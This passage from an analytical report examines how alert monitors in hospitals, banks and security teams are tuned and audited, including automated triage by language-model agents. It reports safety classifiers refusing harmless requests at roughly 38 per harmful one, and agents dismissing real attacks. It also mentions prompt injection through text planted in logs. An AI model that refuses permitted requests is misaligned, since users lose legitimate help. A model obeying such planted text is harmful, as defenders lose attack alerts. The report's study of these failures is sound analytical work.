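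The labelled alerts need to be a random sample. A team that reviews the highest-scoring alerts first labels those most likely to be real, and its recorded precision can fall simply because it had time to review lower-scoring alerts too.

A fall in sensitivity takes longer to confirm. In the same shift, sensitivity drops from 80% to 75%. Even if the organisation learned of all 100 real cases each month, the monthly estimate of sensitivity would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. The organisation would need about 580 cases, nearly six months' worth, before the drop equalled three standard errors.

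### Adding up small falls with a CUSUM chart

A team that can label only 100 alerts a month can still detect the fall by combining months. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how far the measure has fallen short:

**new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + normal precision − allowance − observed precision)**

The allowance stops small dips from building up. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025), it is usually half the smallest fall the team wants to catch quickly. In the running example, the allowance is half of 3.8 points, or 1.9 points, so a month adds to the total only if precision is below 5.5%. A better month reduces the total, but never below zero. The chart gives a warning when the total passes a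 limit, which is 5 points in this example.

In this illustration, the fall happens at the start of month 5:

| Month | Real cases in 100 alerts | Change to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | +2.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 5 | +0.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 3 | +2.5 | 7.0 (warning) |

None of the last four readings is strong evidence of a decline by itself, because an unchanged monitor finds three or fewer real cases per 100 alerts in about one month out of 18. Four low readings in a row are much less likely to occur by chance.

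A lower limit gives earlier warnings but more false ones. Statisticians measure both with the average run length, the average number of readings before a warning. It should be short after a real fall and long when nothing has changed. For the team in the example, the choices look like this:

| Warning limit | Average delay after the fall | Average time between false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.3 months | Just under 3 years |
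| 5 points | 3.5 months | About 12 years |
| 10.5 points (4 standard errors) | About 6 months | More than a century |

Four standard errors is a common default, but it would be a poor choice for this team because it would delay detection of a decline by nearly three months to avoid one false warning every 12 years.

The allowance matters as much as the limit. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), simulated a daily performance measure that dropped from 0.86 to 0.83. The measure's day-to-day standard deviation was 0.05, so the drop was 0.6 standard deviations.

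| Allowance (standard deviations) | Limit (standard deviations) | Average delay | Average time between false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 27 days | 404 days |
| 0.6 | 5 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 1 | 4 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 1 | 5 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The last two delays are long because the allowance is larger than the drop. A typical day after the drop still reduces the total, so the total reaches the limit only after a run of unusually bad days. A standard approximation suggests that a chart with an allowance of half the drop, or 0.3 standard deviations, could match the last row's rate of false warnings with a delay of about 50 days.

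Larger changes show up much faster. The same researchers ran a cancer-detection model on 100 mammograms a day and simulated a hospital that starts filtering noise out of its images. The model's specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, about 1.6 standard deviations, and the CUSUM signalled within three or four days on average at the more sensitive settings. They tracked specificity because the data contained too few cancers to track sensitivity. Their paper *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports an average delay of five days for a change of 1.5 standard deviations, with 293 days between false warnings.

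Default settings don't guarantee a particular rate of false warnings. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM limits on clinical risk models in 48 simulated runs, each with a shift added at a known point. A limit of four standard deviations produced a false warning about every ten time windows. Doubling the limit extended that to 52 windows, but the average detection delay rose from 1.5 windows to 2.9 and the number of missed shifts rose from seven to ten. An organisation can instead decide how many false warnings it will accept and calculate the settings from that. Prathapan has presented an FDA tool, AIM-CU, that does this calculation and estimates the delay.

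### Checks that need no outcomes

Counting alerts requires no labels and can reveal a change almost immediately. The monitor in the running example normally raises about 36 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of about 6 if alerts arrive independently. After the population shift, it raises about 69 a day, more than five standard deviations above normal, so the change is detectable on the first day. The count doesn't show whether the extra alerts are correct, and a gradual shift would take longer to detect.

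Other checks compare the distribution of scores or of individual inputs, such as patients' ages, with an earlier period. Banks and payment companies often use the population stability index (PSI). They divide the earlier values into bands, usually ten of equal size, and measure how each band's share has changed:

**PSI = sum over bands of (share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)**

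By convention, a PSI above 0.2 indicates a significant shift, but the shift in the running example would fall below that threshold. If the scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve and all rise enough to double the false-positive rate, PSI is only about 0.07. Alerts come from roughly the top 1% of scores, so a small movement of the whole distribution can double the number of alerts.

Checks on inputs can also react to harmless changes, and neither they nor checks on outputs can reliably replace data on outcomes. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representation that chest X-ray models build from an image, without changing the models' outputs. A check on the representation gave a warning in all six tests, and a check on the outputs gave none. When they altered the images themselves, for example by blurring them, the representation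 check gave a warning 97% of the time and the output check 52%. Checks on outputs better predicted how much the models' probability estimates worsened, but a check on the representation best predicted losses in AUROC.

Real hospital data also show that some changes cause detectable shifts and others do not. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that predicts deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. An upgraded troponin blood test, used to diagnose heart attacks, caused no detectable shift. Changes in how often one hospital performed two other blood tests did cause shifts, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. Detection also depended on the length of the comparison period. Pooling the patients from the COVID-19 period revealed no shift, but a rolling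 14-day window revealed one in April 2020.

The most serious weakness of label-free checks is that they miss changes to which cases are real when the cases look the same as before. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested three kinds of label-free check on 590,540 online card payments. The checks reacted in all five monthly windows when noise was added to three inputs, but in none when a growing share of fraud was instead relabelled as legitimate. In the last window, the relabelling reduced the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, to 0.008, compared with 0.142 without it. The checks were certain to miss the relabelling because it left the inputs unchanged, but a similar change can occur in practice when criminals learn to make their payments look ordinary.

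The first result isn't a clear success either. In the first month, the model's F1 score was essentially the same with the added noise (0.179) as without it (0.178), so the check's reaction did not indicate worse performance.

Some tools estimate performance from the model's scores. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the average score among the alerts estimates precision. Solozobov points out that this method fails when the meaning of a score changes, and that it then usually overestimates the model's performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead tracks disagreement between models, which should rise when cases become unfamiliar. Disagreement wouldn't rise if a new kind of fraud caused all the models to make the same mistake.

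### How label delay limits detection

A team cannot detect a fall in precision until it knows which alerts were correct. Detection therefore takes at least as long as it takes to label an alert true or false, plus the time needed to gather enough labels to distinguish a real decline from chance variation.

If the team in the running example labels 100 alerts a month and outcomes take two months to settle, a CUSUM with a limit of 5 points gives a warning, on average, five and a half months after the fall. By then the monitor has raised about 5,500 extra false alerts and missed more than 25 extra real cases. Labelling every alert would cut the wait to about three months, but the two-month delay would remain.

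Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model, according to Solozobov. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a check that gave a warning when precision fell by more than 5% from its starting level. With immediate labels, the warning came soon after the decline began, and with labels a week late it came several steps later. With labels a month late, the check gave no warning before the simulation ended. However, the delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, so a longer run might have produced a warning.

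A bank can use early outcomes, such as the share of alerts confirmed within seven days, if it compares months at the same age. This works only while outcomes keep arriving at the same pace. A new form for disputing payments, for example, could speed up reports and look like a change in fraud. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes delays unrelated to the model's decision or the outcome, which only make measured performance out of date, from delays related to either, which can also bias it.

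A bank can shorten the delay itself by telephoning the cardholders behind a random sample of alerts instead of waiting for disputes.

### False warnings from drift detectors

Drift detectors, which check for shifts in data, are monitors too, and people can tire of their warnings. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Singh (2026) measured how often five detectors gave a warning when nothing had changed. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring five times, drawing each day's cases at random from the same set of about 30,000 records from Adult Income, a standard dataset with 14 features. The table shows the average number of days with a false warning.

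| Cases per day | PSI | Adversarial validation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | LSDD | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. The last two methods compare many features at once. PSI did badly on small samples because chance inflates it. With ten bands and 50 cases, chance produces an average PSI of about 0.18 for every feature, just under the usual limit of 0.2.

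Singh then gradually raised the ages of people in the data over ten days, with 200 cases a day. When the shift reached 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test took 2.0 days to detect it, PSI 2.6, LSDD 3.6 and adversarial validation 6.4. MMD never detected it, so its low rate of false warnings had little value. Singh recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as the default for tabular data, PSI only above about 200 cases per batch, and adversarial validation where avoiding false warnings matters most.

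Singh also recommends correcting for repeated tests when stability matters most, but the experiment offers little support for this. The text describes a large reduction in false warnings, but the reported figures are the same with and without the correction. The uncorrected figures are also surprisingly low, because one test a day at the usual 5% level should give a false warning on 1.5 days in 30, and 14 independent tests a day should do so on about 15.

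The problem grows with the number of features. If a hospital tested each of the Epic sepsis model's 66 features daily at the 5% level, and the tests were independent, it could expect 3.3 false warnings a day and at least one on 97% of days.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Each feature is then tested at a level of 0.076%, and the chance of any false warning falls to about 5% a day. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes this as the conservative choice. The correction still allows about 18 false warnings a year, because it accounts for the number of features but not the number of days. Allowing only one a year would require a level about 18 times stricter, or roughly 0.004%. Stricter levels also make real shifts harder to detect. At 0.076%, a test needs roughly twice as many cases as at 5% to have the same 90% chance of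 detecting a shift in one feature.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict when several features have changed. It ranks the 66 p-values, each the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed, from smallest to largest. It finds the last rank at which the p-value is no more than 5% × rank / 66 and flags every feature up to that rank. This keeps the expected share of flags that are false to at most 5%. On days when nothing has changed, there is about a 5% chance of a false flag.

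Neither method accounts for checking the same growing set of data every day and stopping at the first significant result. "Anytime-valid" tests, which Solozobov describes, are designed for this. They limit the chance of ever giving a false warning, however often people check, but usually need more data to detect a given change.

False warnings also add up when an organisation runs many CUSUM charts. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tracked the findings that two AI products reported on chest X-rays at a British hospital trust. They simulated each chart 5,000 times and set its limit so that the chance of a false warning was about 5%. Each finding had one chart for increases and one for decreases, so a product that reported ten findings would have 20 charts and, on average, about one false warning over the study.

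### A worked monitoring plan

A team can combine a few of these checks, using the fast ones to catch sudden changes and the slow ones to see whether performance has declined. The levels below suit the running example, and another organisation would need to set its own from past data.

| When | Check | Level that triggers action | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Number of alerts (normally 36) | Below 18 or above 54 | Look for changed settings, broken data feeds or a new source of alerts |
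| Weekly | Number of unopened alerts | More than 230, about a week's work | Review in score order and find out whether volume or staffing has changed |
| Monthly | Real cases in a random 100 alerts, added to a CUSUM | Total above 5 points | Label about 730 alerts to confirm the fall, then compare precision by rule |
| Quarterly | 800 cases from just below the threshold and 200 from the rest | Nine or more real cases in the 800 (normally four) | Review the threshold and look for a new kind of case |

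The daily check would give a false warning by chance about once a year, and the monthly and quarterly checks would each give one about once every 12 years. Real alert counts vary more than this calculation assumes, for example because of weekends and holidays, so the daily limits may need to be wider.

Published plans often set thresholds without allowing for chance or for how rare alerts are. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* suggests a warning when PSI exceeds 0.25, which the shift in the running example would never reach. *AEGIS*, a framework for governing medical AI, rejects a sepsis model if its sensitivity is below 65% and sends it for clinical review if its sensitivity is between 65% and 66%. Even if all 4,067 patients in its test set had sepsis, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, too large to reliably distinguish 65% from 66%.

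A warning should start an investigation and only rarely lead to pausing the monitor. After the shift, the monitor in the example still flags 75 of the 100 real cases each month, and switching it off would lose all 75 of those alerts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that block unsafe outputs or route urgent cases, and advises checking that the fallback works before disabling such a system. Here, the fallback could be the monitor's previous version, a higher threshold or extra rounds by nurses.

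The plan should therefore specify who can mute a rule and who can pause the whole monitor. The senior reviewer on duty could mute a single rule that is flooding the queue, if someone reviews a sample of the muted alerts the next day. Pausing the whole monitor could require approval from both the head of the service, such as the chief nurse or the head of fraud investigation, and the person responsible for the model. In an emergency, either could act alone and explain the decision within a day. Neither should be able to cancel the quarterly check to save staff time, as managers at U.S. Bank did with their below-threshold tests.

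The organisation also needs to keep its scores and inputs for longer than outcomes take to arrive. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. They extracted the data from their second site after that period had passed, so they could not analyse the site's inputs or AI outputs.

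## What reduces false alerts, and what it costs in missed cases

A team with too many false alerts can change the monitor's threshold, put the alerts in a better order, have software review them first, or present them differently. Any of these can make the work easier while more real cases go unnoticed, so end-to-end detection, the share of real cases caught by the whole process, is a better measure of success than the number of alerts removed.

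Making a monitor better at telling real cases from harmless ones is the way to reduce false alerts that is least likely to hide real cases. Redesigned security rules, which cut alerts by 98% in one live test, partly did this. Extra information can also help. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) cites a sepsis model that was developed on 218,715 hospital episodes and took 73% of its predictors from clinicians' written notes. It caught 93% of sepsis cases and produced 39.6% fewer false positives than the best rule-based alternative. A team that can't improve its monitor this way has to decide how many false alerts it will accept for each extra real case it catches.

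### Thresholds set from costs

Suppose a monitor gives a case a probability p of being real. If nobody reviews the case, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If somebody does, the expected waste is (1 − p) times the cost of a needless review. The two are equal when p reaches this threshold:

**threshold = cost of a needless review / (cost of a needless review + cost of a miss)**

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) gives an example in which a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The monitor should then flag any case with at least a 1/11 (about 9.1%) chance of being real.

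By that standard, the monitor in the running example flags too much. Only 7.4% of its alerts are real. Reviewing all 1,079 prevents 80 misses, which would justify 800 needless reviews, but it takes 999. Lowering the threshold adds ten real alerts and 1,998 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than about 200 needless reviews, or $4,000 at $20 of staff time per review. A missed case of sepsis does far more harm than that, but most missed fraudulent card payments don't. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every real alert they open. If they recognise 40%, a miss has to do as much harm as about 500 needless reviews, or $10,000.

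Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the 9.1% threshold on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic with labelled attacks, and compared it with the usual 50%. They first adjusted the scores used with the lower threshold to make them better estimates of probability.

| Model | Threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression | 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 |
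| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest | 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 |

Misses fell by at least 90% while false alarms rose by 50% to 57%. The trade-off looks this favourable largely because the data contain tens of thousands of attacks. Logistic regression added about one false alarm for every three extra attacks it caught, whereas the running example adds 200 false alarms for each extra real case caught.

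The formula requires scores that are accurate probabilities, and it assumes every review adds the same burden. The second assumption fails when a team is at capacity, because each added alert can displace another that might have been real. Such a team may do better to start from the number of alerts it can handle.

### Alert budgets

Martin-Loeches and Cai propose that intensive care units agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In their example, a 20-bed unit recalculates each patient's score six times daily, which produces 120 scores a day. An alert rate of 5% means six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. If 20% of alerts are right, staff can expect about five of the six to need no action. If the unit will tolerate at most two alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be worth acting on, the alert rate can't exceed 1.7% and precision must be at least 33%. Developers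 then look for the model with the highest sensitivity within those limits. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that these numbers aren't recommendations, because an acceptable burden depends on staffing, urgency and the harm from a missed deterioration.

We can estimate that harm from the illustration's numbers, although it gives no figure itself. Six alerts a day at 20% precision include 1.2 correct ones, and two alerts at 33% include about 0.67. If the same model produces both, the tighter budget removes roughly 3.5 false alerts and 0.53 correct ones each day. That is about 195 correct alerts a year, though some would be repeats or concern patients whom the nurses were already watching. The unit loses one correct alert for every 6.5 false ones it avoids. This is worthwhile if staff value a correct alert at less than 6.5 needless checks, or if they respond much better to the remaining alerts.

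An alert budget can, however, become a cap like the one at U.S. Bank, which also based its number of alerts on how many staff it had. Managers can keep either limit in place long after the number of customers or patients has outgrown it.

Testing below the threshold answers much of this objection because it shows how many real cases the unit misses because of the budget. In the running example, one more reviewer could handle 200 more alerts a month and would find about one more real case. At U.S. Bank, where about half of the transactions reviewed in such tests led to a report, the same 200 reviews might have produced 100 reports. A manager could reasonably decline to hire another reviewer in the running example but would struggle to justify that decision at U.S. Bank. This works only while the tests continue, so a unit could have the budget expire unless someone presents a recent test result.

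Martin-Loeches and Cai apply similar reasoning to withheld alerts. Their proposed model would not issue an alert when its estimate was too uncertain, and they want studies to report how often patients deteriorated in those cases. Otherwise, a model could stay within its alert budget by withholding alerts for the patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

### Risk-based alerting

Ranking does not reduce the number of alerts, but it changes which ones reviewers open before they run out of time. Many security monitors provide only a severity level for each rule, which is too crude to rank alerts well. Risk-based alerting, which users of Splunk's software have promoted since 2018, also takes surrounding alerts into account. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic might each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day could mean that malware is stealing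 data.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) carried out the first systematic evaluation of risk-based alerting in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They reduced practitioners' advice to three hypotheses about which alerts are likely to be real and added two of their own, severity and irregular timing. The table shows how well each hypothesis ranked alerts on its own, using its best-performing time window.

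| An alert is more likely to be real if… | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| its rule has a high severity level | 0.72 |
| many alerts concern the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| different rules trigger on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| alerts of its type are rare that day | 0.48 |
| alerts of its type don't recur at regular intervals | 0.57 |
| All five combined | 0.92 |

The averages cover eight datasets from five environments, one a company's production network and four simulated. To test the combination fairly, the researchers set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven.

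For the two datasets where attacks were rarest, they also calculated what a team would find if it had time to check only the top 10% of alerts.

| Dataset | True alerts | False alerts | True alerts in the top 10%, combined ranking | True alerts in the top 10%, severity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 44 | 9,142 | 43 | 28.6 |
| DEDALE Sigma | 51 | 1,768 | 50 | 7.7 |

On either dataset, a team that read only the top 10% of alerts in the combined ranking would miss one true alert. Most of the alerts it read would still be false. In the first dataset, the top 10% is about 920 alerts, and fewer than 5% of them are true, so reviewers could still become sceptical.

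Ranking alerts by rarity or irregular timing did no better than chance on average, but the results for rarity varied widely between datasets. Rarity ranked alerts almost perfectly (0.99) in the AIT-ADS Suricata data, where fewer than 1% of alerts were true. It ranked them almost exactly backwards (0.02) in a dataset where attacks caused 98% of the alerts, because a noisy attack triggers so many alerts that they are no longer rare.

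The headline result also requires a delay, because the combined ranking uses alerts from both before and after the one it scores. With an hour-long window, the delay is half an hour. When the researchers limited the ranking to earlier alerts, as a team that needs immediate rankings would have to, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone. They call this loss manageable. That seems fair for the four longest datasets, which cover between four and 27 days and on which the limited version averaged 0.89, against 0.71 for severity. On the other four, which each last less than two hours and offer little history, it averaged 0.61 and did worse than severity.

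This ranking is most likely to place an attack too low if the attack triggers only one alert on an otherwise quiet machine. Uetz and colleagues note that attackers could spread their steps over a longer period than the windows cover, although a single step often triggers several rules. The datasets contain few independent attacks, so finding 43 of 44 alerts is much weaker evidence than finding 43 of 44 attacks would be. Only the company's data include real everyday activity, and even there the attack was simulated. No analysts took part, so the effect on alert fatigue is still an assumption.

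*CT0* (2026), a much larger test, supports the idea that bursts of alerts are informative. It grouped 1.59 million alerts from the AIT-ADS collection by machine, rule and five-minute period. A team that had time to review a quarter of the groups and started with those containing the most alerts would have seen 42.4% of the groups linked to attacks, but would have missed more than half. Using a learned model's ranking, the team would have seen only 6.0%, compared with the 25% expected from a random order.

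Practitioners report good results from risk-based alerting. Uetz and colleagues cite a 2019 conference talk in which an organisation's "true positive rate" rose from 7.07% to 33%. This appears to mean precision, since an organisation that caught only 7% of attacks would be unlikely to know about the rest. If so, the share of alerts that were real rose from about one in 14 to one in three. However, a team could achieve the same rise by discarding most of its real alerts along with nearly all of its false ones.

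### Automated first review

A second model can review each alert before a person does, closing those that look harmless and passing on the rest. It may be a simple classifier that compares the alert with earlier ones, or an agent built on a language model that searches the logs around the alert before deciding whether to close it.

*Agentic Security* (2026) calculates the effect of adding a second stage whose errors are independent of the first's. A case must pass both stages to raise an alert, so their sensitivities multiply, as do their false-positive rates. In the paper's example, 5% of cases are real. The first stage flags 90% of the real cases and 30% of the harmless ones, and the second passes on 85% of the real cases and 10% of the harmless ones it receives. Adding the second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%. The paper describes the drawback as one more model call for each alert,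 but sensitivity also falls from 90% to 76.5%. Precision improves less if both stages use the same family of model, because they then tend to flag the same harmless cases.

Human review also leads to more missed attacks as it reduces false alerts. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a model in which analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. When they review all alerts instead of 12%, the false-alarm probability drops from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also drops, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

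The largest live test comes from the security company Sophos. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a classifier that uses how analysts recently handled similar alerts, such as those of the same type or about the same user account, to predict whether an analyst would open an investigation. It closes the alert if the predicted likelihood is low enough. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

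That rate is low, but it applies to a large number of alerts. In the data used to develop the system, analysts had investigated about 13% of alerts. If the same share of live alerts deserved investigation, 1.36% of that share would be roughly 5,700 alerts, though one attack can trigger several. Like other filters trained on dismissals, the system learns from analysts' decisions and can repeat their mistakes.

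Language-model agents don't need such training, but in early tests they often dismissed real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them related to an attack. The model could search the network's logs, and the paper compared five common ways of organising its work. The simplest, a few searches followed by a verdict, wrongly dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The other four used more computation and dismissed even more, up to 70.2%.

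Two problems account for many of these errors. When a search returned nothing, the agents tended to treat the empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless. One approach dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30% when at least one search found something. Asking the model to check its own work also introduced more errors than it fixed. In one approach, self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

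Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, in which one agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA can close an alert only if it finds positive evidence that the alert is harmless or completes a sufficiently thorough search. On the same 1,247 alerts, it dismissed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that were related to the attack. It cost about 11 cents per alert.

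The benchmark makes this look more impressive than it is. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest, missing five attack alerts and raising no false ones, which beats AIDA on both counts. AIDA also missed most of the rarer attack alerts, including all three from service scanning and one of the two that showed the attacker gaining administrator rights. Those numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but a security team would least want to miss the alerts about administrator rights. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. Results also depended on the underlying model. In a smaller test, the same design caught 93% of attack alerts with one open-weight model and 9% with another.

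*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tests a simpler design, in which a language model chooses searches, summarises the results and gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. The researchers ran each of four models 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on logs from a quiet period. The models called the attack benign in 0% to 4% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini never did so, but it called the quiet period uncertain in every run, so analysts would have had to review everything. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku also never called the attack benign, and it correctly cleared 89% of the quiet runs. All the attack runs used the same attack and started from an alert that the researchers invented, so they measure consistency and are weak evidence of how the models would handle other attacks.

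Ndichu and colleagues found evidence from production or field use in only a small subset of their 87 core studies of such systems. They recommend reporting how much a filter shortens the queue at a fixed false-negative rate, measured on alerts newer than its training data. This makes it harder to present a shorter queue as a success in itself.

### When automated review raises end-to-end detection

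An automated reviewer that misses real alerts can still help if the people who review alerts after it were missing more. The next table applies the error rates from Tsegai and colleagues' main test to the running example's 1,079 alerts, and assumes the human reviewers are as skilled as before.

| First review | Real alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Recognised if both errors count equally | Recognised if a miss counts 10 times as much |
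|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1,000 reviews in random order) | 74 | 926 | 30 | 60 |
| Simplest agent | 48 | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| AIDA | 78 | 12 | 75 | 77 |

With even the simplest agent, reviewers who weigh false alerts and missed cases equally would recognise 48 cases instead of 30, because nearly everything the agent passes on is real. Reviewers who already take misses seriously would recognise 48 instead of 60 with the same agent. An organisation therefore needs to know how many real alerts its own staff recognise before it can judge an automated reviewer.

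The figures for AIDA are probably too optimistic. They depend on its error rates carrying over to other alerts, which is doubtful because most of the test alerts were easy. The false alerts that get past an agent are also likely to be the ones that look most like attacks, so people would find them harder to tell from real ones.

### Two-stage screening by AI developers

AI developers use two stages mainly to save the computing power needed to run a large model on every conversation. In Anthropic's production system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the first stage is a linear probe, a classifier that reads the main model's internal activity and needs very little computing power. The second stage is a stronger set of classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that such a combination achieves most of the larger classifier's performance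 with little more computing power than the probe alone. The second stage receives only the cases that the first stage flags, so the system's overall sensitivity can't exceed that of the first stage.

Anthropic estimates missed cases from the number of serious vulnerabilities that testers find per thousand queries, and it tracks false alerts through how often the system refuses requests in real use. For an earlier version without the low-compute first stage, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. These classifiers block content without waiting for a reviewer, so a false alert denies a user a harmless request. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a rate of 0.38% would mean that the classifiers refused about 38 harmless conversations for each harmful one, even if they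 caught every harmful one.

### Auditing closed alerts

When an automated reviewer wrongly closes an alert, no person opens it and it is recorded as harmless. The organisation has no reason to look again unless the harm comes to light some other way. An attacker may even be able to cause the mistake. Eilertsen and colleagues warn of prompt injection, in which someone plants text that manipulates a language model. An agent that reads logs will also read any text attackers have planted in them.

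The share of closures that are correct is misleading for the same reason as negative predictive value. In the running example, the simplest agent would close about 1,030 alerts a month, and 97% of those closures would be correct, but the other 3% would be 32 of the 80 real alerts.

An organisation can find such mistakes by having people review a random sample of closed alerts. If it audits 100 a month, auditors should expect about three real cases in each sample with the simplest agent, and they would find none in only about one month out of 25. With AIDA, only about one closure in 400 would be wrong, so they would find none in more than three months out of four. An audit of this size can therefore reveal a bad agent quickly, but it takes much longer to show that an agent is good. If auditors find no mistakes in 100 closures, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.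 Lowering that limit to 0.25% would take a year of samples with no errors, or 1,200 closures.

These figures hold only if auditors recognise every real case. If auditors were as sceptical as the reviewer who minimises total errors, they would recognise only about a quarter, and nearly half of the monthly audits would find nothing wrong with the simplest agent. A slower review by senior staff, or mixing closed alerts into the ordinary queue without marking them, would make the audit more reliable.

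A random sample will also rarely include uncommon types of alert, such as the administrator-rights alert that AIDA missed. The organisation could audit every closed alert of the few types it fears most and a random sample of the rest, weighting the results as in below-threshold testing. Auditing within a day may also leave the team time to act if it finds that an intruder's alert was closed.

In medical screening, a second safeguard is to routinely rescreen patients whose result was negative. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) tests a small local model that decides which eye images to send to a larger one. The local model failed to send 3 of the 298 images that showed disease serious enough for referral. The paper recommends rescreening and auditing missed cases after deployment. Rescreening works for a disease that progresses slowly,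 but a hospital can't rely on it for sepsis, which progresses quickly.

### Tiers, explanations and confidence displays

There is only weak evidence that changing how alerts look helps, although it is cheap and seems to carry little risk because it removes no alerts. The systematic review *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* compared designs for drug-safety alerts in 39 studies published between 2007 and 2017. Prescribers were least likely to accept advice from pop-ups that interrupted their work, the most common design. Of the main alternatives, only tailoring alerts to the roles of pharmacists and prescribers appeared to increase acceptance. The others were tiering alerts by risk, offering shortcuts for common corrections, and requiring a reason for each override.

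Tiers may still be useful despite the null results. The studies measured acceptance in incompatible ways, so the reviewers could not pool them. Acceptance is also an imperfect goal, because accepting more wrong advice doesn't make a prescriber safer. Role tailoring may work because it sends some alerts to a pharmacist, who may have more time and knowledge to deal with them. If so, the hospital needs to check that its pharmacists can handle the extra work.

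Explanations seem to matter less to users' trust than a monitor's record of accuracy. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite interviews with clinicians who trusted a sepsis monitor because they had found it accurate, not because of any explanation of how it worked. Explanations can also do harm. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite research in which people trusted a model too much because it seemed easy to interpret, even when its predictions were unreliable.

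Chowdhury and Tanvir studied confidence displays without human participants. They assumed that analysts who saw a raw confidence score would escalate only alerts scored above 70%, and that analysts who saw an adjusted score with a recommendation would follow the 9.1% threshold. The fall in missed attacks therefore shows the effect of the threshold, not the display. Under these assumptions, raw scores increased misses from 23,693 to 32,490 with logistic regression but only from 27,400 to 27,509 with the random forest. The proposed display also has a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, but the 9.1% threshold already escalates those alerts. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed an experiment with 40 participants but have left it for future work.

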